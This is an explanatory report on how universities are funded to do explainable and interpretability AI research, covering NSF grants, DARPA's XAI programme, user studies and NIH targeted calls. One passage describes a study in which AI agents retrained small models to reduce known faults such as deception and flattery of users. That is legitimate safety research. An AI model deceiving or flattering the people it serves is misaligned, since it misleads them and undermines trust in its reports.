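# Grants and incentives for university research on explainable and interpretable AI

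## What interpretability research is and how universities are paid to do it

Explainable AI and interpretability are overlapping fields that study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems arrive at their outputs. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through long chains of arithmetic. A training procedure automatically adjusts the numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, on examples, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers therefore know how they trained a network but not what rules it follows. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what such systems do and what people understand of how they do it, and warn that it may widen as the systems grow.

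University groups worked on interpretability long before it had a name. Since 2016, governments, charities and companies have set up programmes to fund more of this work. The programmes differ in who picks the topic, how long support lasts and what the university must provide in return. Some provide computers or access to a model instead of money.

### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide loan applications based on each applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode. When one applicant asks why she was refused, the bank might explain that her debt payments take 45% of her income, and that it would have approved the loan at 35%. This explanation gives her a fact she can check and a change she could make, but it leaves out nearly everything about the network. How good it is depends partly on how people respond to it, so a researcher has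 to test whether applicants understand it, and whether those who see it spot a mistaken refusal more often than those who see no explanation.

A regulator would want an explanation that covers all applicants, which an approximate model of the network offers. The researcher runs thousands of applications through the network, records the decisions and fits a simpler model to them, such as a decision tree with a dozen yes-or-no questions. If f(x) is the network's decision on application x and g(x) is the tree's, the tree's fidelity is the share of applications for which g(x) = f(x). A tree with a fidelity of 95% disagrees with the network on one application in twenty, and this applicant's may be among them. Even where the two agree, the network may rely on postcode and the tree on income, because postcode and income are correlated in the data.

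Explaining the network's internal computation requires access to the model internals, which are the weights and the activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to an output). Suppose the researcher finds a group of activations that rise and fall with the average wealth of the applicant's district, although nobody gave the network that figure. She sets those activations to zero and runs the application again. If the refusal becomes an approval and unrelated decisions stay the same, she has causal evidence that the network computes something like district wealth and uses it.

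In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a test of this kind on Pythia-1B, a small language model. They gave the model a text in which a person holds a false belief and asked what that person believes. Switching off a single attention head, a component that carries information between words, cut the share of correct answers from 0.86 to 0.34 but hardly changed the model's general ability to predict text. A finding like that would be useless to the loan applicant as it stands, but it would help someone who has to judge how the bank's network will behave on applications nobody has tried yet.

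### Explainable AI and interpretability

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on AI systems whose outputs come with reasons that a human user can understand. The label became common with a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in 2016. Interpretability is research on making the behaviour and workings of AI systems understandable to humans, whether or not those humans use the system. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch in which researchers look for the computations inside a trained network that cause its behaviour. The applicant's explanation is typical of XAI and the switched-off activations are typical of mechanistic interpretability, while researchers under either label might build the decision tree. The main difference is that researchers in much of XAI test their results on users, while those in mechanistic work test them on the network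 itself.

The histories also differ, although they overlap. Barez and colleagues trace the study of network internals back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks could learn units whose meaning people could read. Visualisations of image-recognition networks followed in 2014. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers did extensive work with probing classifiers, small models that test whether a layer holds information such as a sentence's grammar. In 2020, the "Circuits" research programme, which described networks as readable features joined by understandable algorithms, set the pattern for modern mechanistic work.

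There is no agreed border between explainable AI (XAI) and mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats mechanistic interpretability as a small and demanding part of XAI, but many researchers took it up out of concern for AI safety and do not use the older label. The labels matter for funding because calls for proposals on "explainable AI" and "mechanistic interpretability" will draw different applicants, and researchers have a reason to describe existing work in the terms funders use.

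### How a grant works

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of academic computer science in the United States, and its procedure is fairly typical. It first publishes a call that sets out who may apply, how much they may request and the deadline. In a targeted call, the funder also chooses the topic. For an investigator-initiated grant, the researcher chooses the topic, and the call specifies little about it beyond the discipline.

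The principal investigator (PI), who will lead the project and be responsible for it, writes a proposal with a description of the work (about fifteen pages), a budget, and statements on staff and data. The university submits the proposal because it will be the legal recipient of the grant. An NSF programme officer then asks outside researchers to review it, often as a panel that discusses a batch of proposals together. They judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", or benefit to society. The reviewers advise the programme officer, who recommends an award or a rejection, and senior staff make the decision. The process commonly takes around six months, and most proposals are not funded.

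A funded project typically runs for three to five years. The money pays mainly for people, especially doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, with smaller sums for computing, travel and part of the PI's salary. The PI reports on progress each year but does not have to deliver a particular result. If the planned method fails, she can usually try another with the same general aim.

Part of the award covers indirect costs, which pay for the university's buildings and administration. The university negotiates a rate for these with the federal government, set as a percentage of the project's own costs, excluding some items such as large equipment. If all of a $400,000 project's costs count, a 50% rate brings the university another $200,000, so indirect costs make up a third of the $600,000 award. Charities often pay a rate of 10 to 15%. In 2025 several federal agencies moved to cap their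 own rate at 15%, which would have cut the $200,000 in this example to $60,000, and universities challenged them in court.

### Other ways to pay

US law distinguishes grants from contracts by who the work is for. Under a contract, the agency buys something for its own use, specifies the work, sets delivery dates, and can stop paying if the university misses them. A cooperative agreement serves a public purpose, as a grant does, but agency staff take a substantial part in the project, for example by setting tests that all the funded teams must run.

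A sponsor awards a prize after the work is done, to whoever best meets a criterion it announced in advance. Entrants cover their own costs, even if they win nothing. A fellowship supports a person, usually a student or early-career researcher, for a fixed period and with few conditions on the topic. Computing credits are an allowance of time on a company's or government's machines. They can provide computing power that money for salaries would not cover, but a PI cannot use them to pay a student. A company that values its credits at list price also spends less than the amount it announces.

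### The case for paying universities

A company that studies its own product has a reason to avoid looking for, or publishing, findings that would hurt sales or invite lawsuits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. The universities produced about 2.5 papers for every company paper overall. On misinformation, they produced 53 papers and the companies produced 8. Google DeepMind's published output also fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the paper cites press reports that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons.

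These figures are consistent with the argument about independence but do not prove it. The misinformation count is based on keywords in titles and abstracts. The companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% against 12%). Commercial interest seems to affect which risks a company studies more than whether it studies risk at all.

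A related argument is that some research needs public money because companies lack a commercial reason to do it or publish it. The Washington think tank CNAS argued this in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission to the White House, even though it put US firms' investment in AI at $109.1 billion for 2024. It named interpretability and explainability among the areas for federal funding. The submission is advocacy, and its argument is too broad for interpretability as a whole, because a method that helps a developer monitor or correct its models has obvious commercial value. The argument is more convincing for work that produces nothing to sell, such as replications and comparisons in which a favoured method loses. Mateos-Garcia, writing for the OECD, also describes some older evidence, a 2020 study in which universities worked on a wider range of AI methods than leading companies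 did.

Universities also train the researchers. According to MIT Sloan's summary of work by Thompson and Ahmed, roughly 70% of people with a doctorate in AI were taking jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. These figures are several years old, but they suggest that a grant for a doctoral student often pays to train someone who will then work for a company. A funder may see that as a success or as a subsidy to industry, depending on its aims.

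The case for running studies with human users at universities is that they have psychologists, ethics boards that review experiments on people, and contact with hospitals and courts. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) found that many disciplines have sizeable XAI communities, which seldom publish in the same venues. A university has most of those disciplines, though researchers in them may not talk to each other there either.

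### The case against

Companies own the strongest models, and most of these are closed, so outsiders can send them text and read the replies but cannot see the weights or activations. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships with developers tend to limit access tightly and require the company's approval to publish. These terms weaken the claim to independence where it would matter most. Limited computing power is another constraint, which governments have tried to ease by sharing machines among academics. According to MIT Sloan's summary, industry's models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

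Company papers also tend to have more influence. In the sample of Strauss and colleagues, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect fame, and Strauss and colleagues concede that citation counts do not show where an idea began. Still, a funder that wants its money to change how developers build models has to consider that the developers' own staff are the most cited authors on the subject.

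The newest objection is that AI systems may soon do such research more cheaply than students can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic with agents running on its model Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten known faults of language models, such as deception and flattery of the user, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score on public benchmarks and tried again. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven faults for which humans submitted ideas, the agents' best method overtook the best human one after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the humans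 received $150.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is less lopsided than it looks. The humans had one attempt and saw no scores, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception and the humans closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

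More importantly for this report, none of the ten tasks was in interpretability. Each had a benchmark that returned a score within an hour, which let an agent improve by trial and error. Interpretability mostly lacks such a score. Barez and colleagues spend a long section of their survey proposing common standards of evaluation because the field has none that everyone accepts. The result is therefore a warning about research that already has a numerical score, but only weak evidence about research that doesn't.

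*Mechanist*, the system that Wang and colleagues used on Pythia-1B, comes closer. Its agents form hypotheses about a model's internals, run experiments from a library of 32 methods and check the results. Its developers rate it above two rival systems at reproducing 16 published papers. Groups led from Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore built it, so automation need not take the work away from universities. But in its case studies the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the academics depended on a company for their main tool.

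Whether a university can do a project therefore depends largely on which network the project needs to examine. A university group can fully examine a bank's loan-scoring network if the bank agrees, or an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. Wang and colleagues chose Pythia and another open model, OLMo, for their work on belief because the developers had released weights from every stage of training, which companies seldom do. The size of the laboratories' models is not a serious objection to university research on networks like these, but it is a nearly decisive one to research on the internals of a closed model, unless the developer gives outsiders access.

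### Who does the research now

Nobody appears to have published a current estimate of how much interpretability research comes from universities and how much from companies. The closest is a count by Strauss and colleagues of 795 university papers and 383 company papers on safety and reliability, with interpretability as one of eight categories. But they counted papers from only eleven institutions, which they chose in advance, so the ratio cannot be used to estimate shares for the whole field.

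Counts of the whole field, by contrast, don't divide papers by employer. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times the number a year before. *Unboxing the Black Box* found only 23 publications for 2024 in Scopus, a general index of academic literature. Databases also miss much of what companies write. Strauss and colleagues used the index OpenAlex, which contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect those from the company's website.

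*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on all kinds of large general-purpose models to academic institutions, about three quarters of the total, with 1,425 attributed to industry and 239 to others. A guess from adjacent fields is that universities write most interpretability papers and companies write most of the heavily cited ones. Individual papers can also be hard to assign to one group. For example, the Anthropic study of automated researchers has a first author who held a fellowship from the company and gave a New York University address.

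### Output and effect

A programme's output is what it produced, such as papers, software and trained students, and a funder can count it. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme (the counterfactual). Suppose ten funded groups publish 40 papers on interpretability, and would have published 25 with other funding. The output is 40 papers and the effect is 15 additional papers. If the students who wrote those 15 would otherwise have worked on the security of AI systems, the programme has moved research from one topic to another and added little to the total amount of research.

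Nobody can observe Y₀, so evaluators have to estimate it by comparison. Comparing the years before and after an award attributes to the programme any growth that would have happened anyway, and in a field where the number of papers grew 3.7-fold in one year, almost any programme would look successful. Comparing winners with rejected applicants is also misleading, because reviewers try to pick groups that would have done well regardless. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems on a small scale by having their agents run 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and they found no gain from the human ideas. A funder can approximate this by comparing groups that barely won with those that barely lost, or by drawing lots among proposals that its reviewers rate as equal.

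## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2016 to 2021

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research that could give the US military new technology. It has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers, usually hired for a few years each, choose a problem, design a programme around it and pick outside teams to do the work. They have more control than an NSF programme officer because they set the technical goals and can change the plan during the work. David Gunning created the XAI programme during his third spell at the agency. One of his earlier programmes produced the technology behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He managed XAI until 2019, when Matt Turek took over.

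Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account of the programme in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, but they were all insiders: the two managers, the head of the evaluation team and a technical adviser. They write that DARPA began planning in 2015, when deep learning was advancing quickly and researchers had only a few early methods for explaining it. The agency then spent a year consulting researchers before asking for proposals.

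### The call of August 2016

DARPA published its call on 10 August 2016 and gave teams until 1 November to submit full proposals. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) describes the intended beneficiary as an end user, such as an intelligence analyst whose software flags an item in a mass of video. The analyst has to decide whether to pursue the item or dismiss it as a false alarm. DARPA wanted explanations that would help such users trust a system "appropriately", which means relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

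The call describes three routes to a system that can explain itself:

- **Deep explanation** keeps the neural network but changes its design or training, so that it learns features people can name. Alternatively, researchers can train another network to put the reasons into words, much as existing networks wrote captions for photographs.
- **Interpretable models** replace the network with something people can read. One example in the call is the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules that an algorithm learns from data.
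- **Model induction** leaves the original system alone and infers an approximate model from its inputs and outputs, as with the decision tree fitted to the bank's network in the previous section. The call cites LIME, a method published earlier in 2016, which varies one input slightly many times, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results.

DARPA's reason for funding all three was an "inherent tension between machine learning performance (predictive accuracy) and explainability", which the call asserts but does not support with measurements. Its typical example of an accurate but opaque method is deep learning, and its example of an explainable but less accurate one is decision trees. If the tension exists, no method can suit every use, and developers need a range of options between the two extremes. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress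 report by Gunning and Aha, plots a dozen or so methods by accuracy and explainability, but describes the chart as "notional". Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the work on rule lists that DARPA cited, later argued that for many problems the trade-off does not exist.

Each development team had to build both an explainable model and an interface that presented the model's explanations to users. DARPA expected breakthroughs to come from combining machine learning with human-computer interaction, and it wanted researchers in the two fields to talk to each other. A machine learning group that had never tested software on people therefore had to find partners who had. The requirement was sensible because the two fields seldom publish in the same places.

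The call also ruled out grants. Successful teams would receive procurement contracts, cooperative agreements or "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the usual procurement rules. These arrangements involved much closer supervision than a university researcher would expect from the NSF. Teams had to send a technical report every month, attend six review meetings over four years and host a visit from DARPA at least once a year. They also had to hand over their source code, preferably on terms compatible with open-source release.

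### Teams, phases and money

DARPA chose eleven development teams. Universities led seven, while three companies and the non-profit institute SRI International led the other four, which also had university members. The table, based on the progress report by Gunning and Aha, shows their varied approaches. "Autonomy" means systems that act by themselves, such as drones or software that plays video games, and "data analysis" means sorting or answering questions about images, video and text.

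| Team leader | Test area | Main approach to explanation |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Explanations chosen with a model of what the user believes |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Narratives built from a causal model of the system |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Dialogue about the parts, causes and aims behind a decision |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Pictures and text explaining decisions in strategy games |
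| PARC | Autonomy | Annotated maps of a simulated drone's flight |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Descriptions of an agent's behaviour and the training data behind it |
| SRI International | Data analysis | Written reasons alongside the visual evidence for them |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Artificial neurons matched to concepts such as "wheel" |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analysis | Logical models that users can inspect and correct |
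| Texas A&M University | Data analysis | Simple models trained to mimic deep networks |
| Rutgers University | Data analysis | Training examples chosen to teach users how the model decides |

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results, a role DARPA did not open to outside bids.

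Work began in May 2017. In the 18-month first phase, each team was to test its system on problems it chose itself. In the 30-month second phase, the evaluator would give all the teams in a test area the same problems. Each team would receive training data, build a model and attach its interface. People would then carry out a task with the system's help while the evaluator measured the accuracy of the model and the usefulness of the explanations. The evaluator would also run existing methods on the same problems as a baseline.

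Universities could take part in the programme without leading a team. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, announced a four-year contract worth close to $8 million for a project called CAMEL. Its partners were Brown University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a small firm, Roth Cognitive Engineering. The company did not announce how the four organisations would divide the money, which averages about $2 million a year in total.

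One of the project's test cases was a network that detects pedestrians in photographs. The user names concepts that matter in this setting, and CAMEL looks for how the network represents them internally. It then adds or removes each concept and records the effect on the network's decisions. It builds a causal model from the results, and its interface turns that model into a narrative explaining the network's decisions. Wang and colleagues used the same experimental logic in 2026 when they switched off part of a language model to see what that part did.

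The cost of the whole programme is harder to establish. DARPA's budget request of February 2018 listed $11.1 million for XAI in the 2017 fiscal year, $18.4 million in 2018 and $22.0 million in 2019, a total of $51.5 million. The 2019 figure was a request, and the programme ran until 2021. Two more years at the 2019 level would bring the total to about $95 million. This is probably too high, because DARPA tends to spend less on a programme as it nears its end. Funding for one cybersecurity programme in the same document fell from $22.5 million to $5.7 million in two years.

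As a rough check, multiplying the Charles River contract by eleven gives $88 million. But Charles River was one of only three teams working in both test areas, so it may have received more than most. A total of $70 million to $90 million seems plausible, but it is a guess from incomplete figures.

### What changed during the programme

DARPA never provided the common test problems that it was still promising in its 2018 budget request. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were describing problems that the developers and the evaluator would select together. The teams eventually worked on a variety of problems because, according to Gunning and colleagues, it soon became clear that exploring many approaches in many settings would be more valuable.

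They may have been right, since a single test could hardly have suited both a drone pilot's map and a system that answers questions about photographs. But without shared problems, nobody could compare the eleven systems directly or say which of the three routes worked best. Each team could still compare its own system with and without explanations, and with a standard system that gave none, so the programme could produce evidence that a particular explanation helped particular users.

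The psychology team also had to lower its aims. DARPA had asked it for a computational model, a program that would predict how effective an explanation would be and could have replaced many experiments on people. Gunning and colleagues concede that this proved "a bridge too far". The team instead produced a descriptive model, a diagram of the steps by which an explanation might help someone, with a way to measure each one. An explanation can succeed at one step and fail at another. If a loan officer sees an explanation of a network's decision, for example, a researcher can ask how satisfied he is with it, test whether he can predict the network's next decision, measure how well he does his job and check whether he knows when to overrule the network.

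With no program to predict the answers, the teams had to run user studies. About 12,700 people took part. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked alone, many on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Unsupervised participants are cheap and quick to recruit, but they are unlikely to be intelligence analysts or drone operators, so their results are weaker evidence about the users DARPA had in mind. Each study needed approval from a local ethics board and then from a Defense Department office, a second step that university laboratories do not normally face.

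The Naval Research Laboratory team also built an "explanation scoring system" for the final year, which scored the design of user studies rather than the explanations themselves. It covered the choice of task and participants, the hypothesis, and how the researchers collected and analysed data. A high score meant that a team had run a sound experiment, even if the experiment showed that its explanations were useless. This is good for a funder, because teams have less reason to choose an easy test if they get credit for a well-designed one.

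Gunning and colleagues concluded from the studies that no method of explanation is universal, because users with different jobs need different things. They also report that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. This supports the pairing DARPA had required, but it is the managers' own judgement and they publish no comparison of teams.

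Gunning and colleagues also retreated from the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that the programme's design had assumed. The programme's own results had undermined this assumption, because some systems became more accurate when researchers trained them to give explanations. A network that learns only to label photographs of birds receives one piece of information per photograph, the species. If it must also name the markings that identify the species, it receives several, and may learn better features. Gunning and colleagues say that training systems to explain may not improve accuracy in every case, and that much work remains to find out when it does.

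### Oregon State's experiments

When Oregon State University announced its award, it planned to start with the video game StarCraft and move on to applications from DARPA, perhaps robots or drones. The university's experiments summarised in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a 2021 paper by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, were still about games.

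For the main comparison of explanations, the researchers built a simple game in which an AI system controls a tank surrounded by four areas and repeatedly chooses which one to attack. The system had learned to play by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as the reward. The researchers divided 124 people into four groups, one of which saw no explanations. The second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that the system attended to. The third saw bars showing how many points of each type the system predicted for each choice, and the fourth saw both.

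After a tutorial, the participants predicted 14 of the system's decisions. After each prediction they saw what the system did, and every group but one also saw an explanation of why. At the end of the two-hour session they described in writing how they thought the system worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

The group with both kinds of explanation described the system significantly better than the group with none, but the groups with only maps or only bars did not. The bars helped people predict the next decision more than the maps did, but success varied widely between decisions in every group, and there was no evidence that predictions improved with practice. Dodge and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. Another reading is that an explanation can help people describe a system better without helping them much to predict what it will do, which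 is what an operator needs to know.

The team then suspected the fault lay partly in the AI system. It had learned which actions were successful but had no model of how the game would develop, so it had no coherent plan to explain. The researchers built another system, in an environment based on StarCraft II, that chose its moves by searching through possible futures. They showed 11 students explanations that included the future states and 11 others explanations that left them out. The first group made 48 remarks about the system's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the sample was small and a more detailed diagram gives people more to remark on.

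Their last study, which had the clearest result, tested a procedure adapted from the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers go over what should have happened, what did happen and why. Participants using it had to answer these questions about the AI system at intervals during a game. They filed an average of 13.2 reports of faulty reasoning, found more of the system's ten known flaws and were correct in more of their reports than participants who had the same explanations but no procedure, who filed an average of 6.3 reports.

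Both groups had the explanations, so the gain came from the procedure for using them. The study does not show how much the explanations themselves contributed. The finding is still useful to funders because a few questions on a form made a bigger difference than the choice between explanation designs had made earlier. A team that only had to publish a new algorithm would have had little reason to look for this effect.

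### Did the programme speed up XAI research?

Gunning and colleagues write that the programme "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research inside and outside it, but they give no figures to support this. The number of papers on explainable AI rose steeply in these years, though much of the rise might have happened without the programme.

Publications were rare before the call. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of about 300 papers from leading AI conferences, contains five from 2014 and three from 2015. By the end of 2022, *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* had collected 5,199 papers from all disciplines. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 from the past decade. The last two totals come from different databases and search terms, so the difference between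 them does not measure growth. Counts of early papers are probably too low, because few researchers used the terms "interpretability" and "explainable AI" before 2016. DARPA may have affected the counts simply by popularising a name people could search for.

The timing fits poorly with the claim that the programme was a catalyst. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* finds that XAI spread fastest into fields outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021. DARPA published its call in the second half of 2016 and no team started work until May 2017, so the programme cannot have caused much of the growth in 2016. The same pattern appears in medicine, which was not one of the programme's test areas.

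The programme did not produce the field's best-known methods either. In the same collection, XAI researchers in computer science most often cited the two papers that introduced LIME and SHAP, a related 2017 method that divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. Both papers came from the University of Washington, which led none of the eleven teams. DARPA had cited LIME in its call as an example of existing work. Other heavily cited papers on the list, about visualising image-recognition networks, date from 2013 and 2014.

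The most obvious alternative cause is deep learning. As companies and hospitals adopted models that were more accurate but harder to understand, more people needed to explain them. DARPA gave this as its reason for starting the programme, so the development that led it to pay for XAI research would have led others to do it anyway. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides from the programme's first year, lists medicine, finance, transport and law alongside military uses.

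European data protection law may also have contributed to the growth in 2018. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018, restricts decisions made entirely by computer and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, but it gave a bank that used a neural network to refuse loans a new reason to worry about explaining its decisions. A paper on the supposed right was the third most cited in the mathematical part of the *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* collection. Because DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* demonstrations also began in May 2018, annual counts cannot separate the possible effects of the law and the programme.

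DARPA differed from the rest of the field by insisting on experiments with people, so a fairer test of its influence is whether such experiments became common. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) found that publications of this kind increased from 2018 onwards. But after screening 1,707 articles, it found only 58 empirical studies that met its criteria.

Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reached a lower figure. Of their 18,254 papers, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested tests with users, and only 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included such a test. The figure is almost certainly too low, since a paper can report a user study without using any of the phrases they searched for. The review of conference papers did not rely on such phrases and found user tests in about one paper in five. Even at that rate, most claims of explainability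 have not been tested on the people who are supposed to benefit.

Many of the tests were also poor. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Others asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that was plainly worse. The Naval Research Laboratory's scoring system was designed to catch faults like these, but researchers outside the programme did not have to use it.

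The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the managers make. DARPA joined a field that was already growing for other reasons, probably helped to spread an existing name, and paid for thousands of people to take part in a kind of experiment that most XAI researchers were not running. It had less success in getting others to run such experiments. DARPA could better estimate the programme's effect by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, but it has not published such a comparison.

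### What is still in use

Most of the programme's topics are still active. Suh and colleagues' 2025 list of common approaches to XAI includes rules, visualisations of deep learning, explanations in words and explanations by example, all of which DARPA's teams had worked on. But most of these approaches already existed in 2016, so their continued use is not evidence that the programme sustained them.

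The work on model internals looks more current now than it did during the programme. The Raytheon BBN team, which included researchers from MIT, matched individual neurons to concepts so the system could report that it had recognised a bicycle from its wheels and handlebars. Mechanistic interpretability researchers still try to assign meanings to parts of a network, though now mainly in language models. The survey by Barez and colleagues traces this research to other origins, including the "Circuits" programme of 2020, so the resemblance may have little to do with DARPA.

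In 2021, Gunning and colleagues wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had become "a distant curiosity", while many of those taking up mechanistic interpretability did so because they feared something like it. DARPA returned to interpretability in 2026 with a new programme, AI Forge.

The teams' code, papers and reports went into a public toolkit, XAITK, which still has a website. This makes the results easier to reuse than those of a typical grant, whose software often disappears when the student who wrote it leaves. There is less evidence that the military adopted them. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a synopsis from the Pentagon's office for testing weapons and equipment, shows that the office was following the work a year after it ended, but not that analysts were using explanations in practice, for example to dismiss false alarms.

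## What it costs to make scientists change topic: targeted calls at the US National Institutes of Health

The best evidence on whether money can get scientists to change topic comes from medicine, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, has let economists study its rejected applicants as well as its winners. DARPA published no comparison with the teams it turned down, so nobody can tell how many researchers its money drew into explainable AI.

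The NIH funds many projects that researchers propose themselves, but it also issues targeted calls, known as requests for applications. Each sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children or treatments for opioid abuse. NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use these calls largely to fund areas where the agency has no active grants. Members of Congress also press for research on particular diseases.

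### Measuring the distance to a new topic

Using NIH data from 2002 to 2009, Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to work on something slightly different. He first needed a measure of "different". He took the algorithm that PubMed, the main database of medical papers, uses to suggest related articles, and applied it to the text of each call and the abstracts of each scientist's earlier papers. The similarity of two documents a and b is

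Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b),

where the sum runs over all topics j. The weight w(j, a) is larger when document a refers to topic j often and when few other documents refer to it at all. Two texts that both mention dengue virus repeatedly therefore get a high score, while two that both mention patients get almost nothing for it.

Myers then paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the calls, making some 20 million pairs, and recorded whether each scientist had applied. On average, between five and six of every 10,000 pairs resulted in an application. The chance of applying rose steeply for the scientists closest to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists also responded to the size of the call's budget, but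 much less.

The raw response to money is misleading, however, because a larger budget also attracts rivals, which may deter some scientists from applying. Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the budget and the similarity, then added up the predictions to estimate how many rivals each scientist would expect. He then estimated the chances again with expected rivals held constant. In one version of the estimates, increasing the budget by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread) brought 2.4 more applications per 10,000 pairs before this correction and 4.1 more after it. Increasing similarity by one standard deviation brought 17.5 more.

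If one unit of similarity raises the chance of applying by σ and one dollar raises it by φ, a scientist who is one unit further from the topic needs σ/φ more dollars to be equally likely to apply. Myers inferred this amount from which calls scientists applied to and which they ignored, rather than by asking them.

### The price of redirection

Getting scientists to change topic is expensive. According to an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a 30% change in direction costs roughly $4 million, far more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants. The average award in one of his samples was about $1.9 million over its life.

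These figures are consistent. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), give the elasticity as about 0.1, so 10% more money buys a 1% change in similarity. If that relationship holds over so wide a range, a 30% change needs 300% more money, or four times the original sum. The sums are expected amounts, which depend on both the size of the award and the chance of winning, so a funder can also raise them by improving the odds.

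A change of one standard deviation is small. Myers gives the example of a virologist whose last project tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next step, and testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away.

Scientists who change topic can need new equipment, and single items in a biomedical laboratory routinely cost more than $100,000. Switching also makes some of their knowledge less valuable and takes them away from contacts and a subject they like, though these losses are harder to see. In Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot*, the physicist Mark Raizen, who gave up an established line of work, says that unrestricted money from his endowed chair let him try new things, and that needing expensive new equipment would have been a barrier. Research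 quality can suffer too. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a study in which papers did worse the further scientists had moved from their previous work. The effect was the same for younger and older scientists, which suggests that the difficulty lies in learning a new field more than in lacking a reputation there.

Myers's price may be too high if the NIH attaches more money to topics that look unpromising. Its staff deliberately choose neglected topics, and scientists may have neglected some of them for that reason. Scientists would then seem less responsive to money than they are. The price may also be too low for a large programme, because the calls were small and scientists near the topic were the most likely to apply. A programme large enough to need people from much further away might have to pay more for each of them.

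### What targeted grants produced

To find out what the grants achieved, Myers needed to compare winners and losers who were equally good. He could do this because the NIH separates scoring from funding. Panels organised by field of science score the proposals, but institutes organised mainly by disease pay for them out of separate budgets. One of two proposals with the same score can therefore be funded while the other is not, because its institute has more money or fewer strong proposals ahead of it in the queue.

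Winners of targeted grants published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, so the calls did change what people worked on. Myers found that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones, apparently because more productive scientists applied for them. He concludes that this may more than offset the extra cost of targeting. After he adjusted for differences between the projects and the people, winning either kind of grant raised his measure of journal quality by about 7%.

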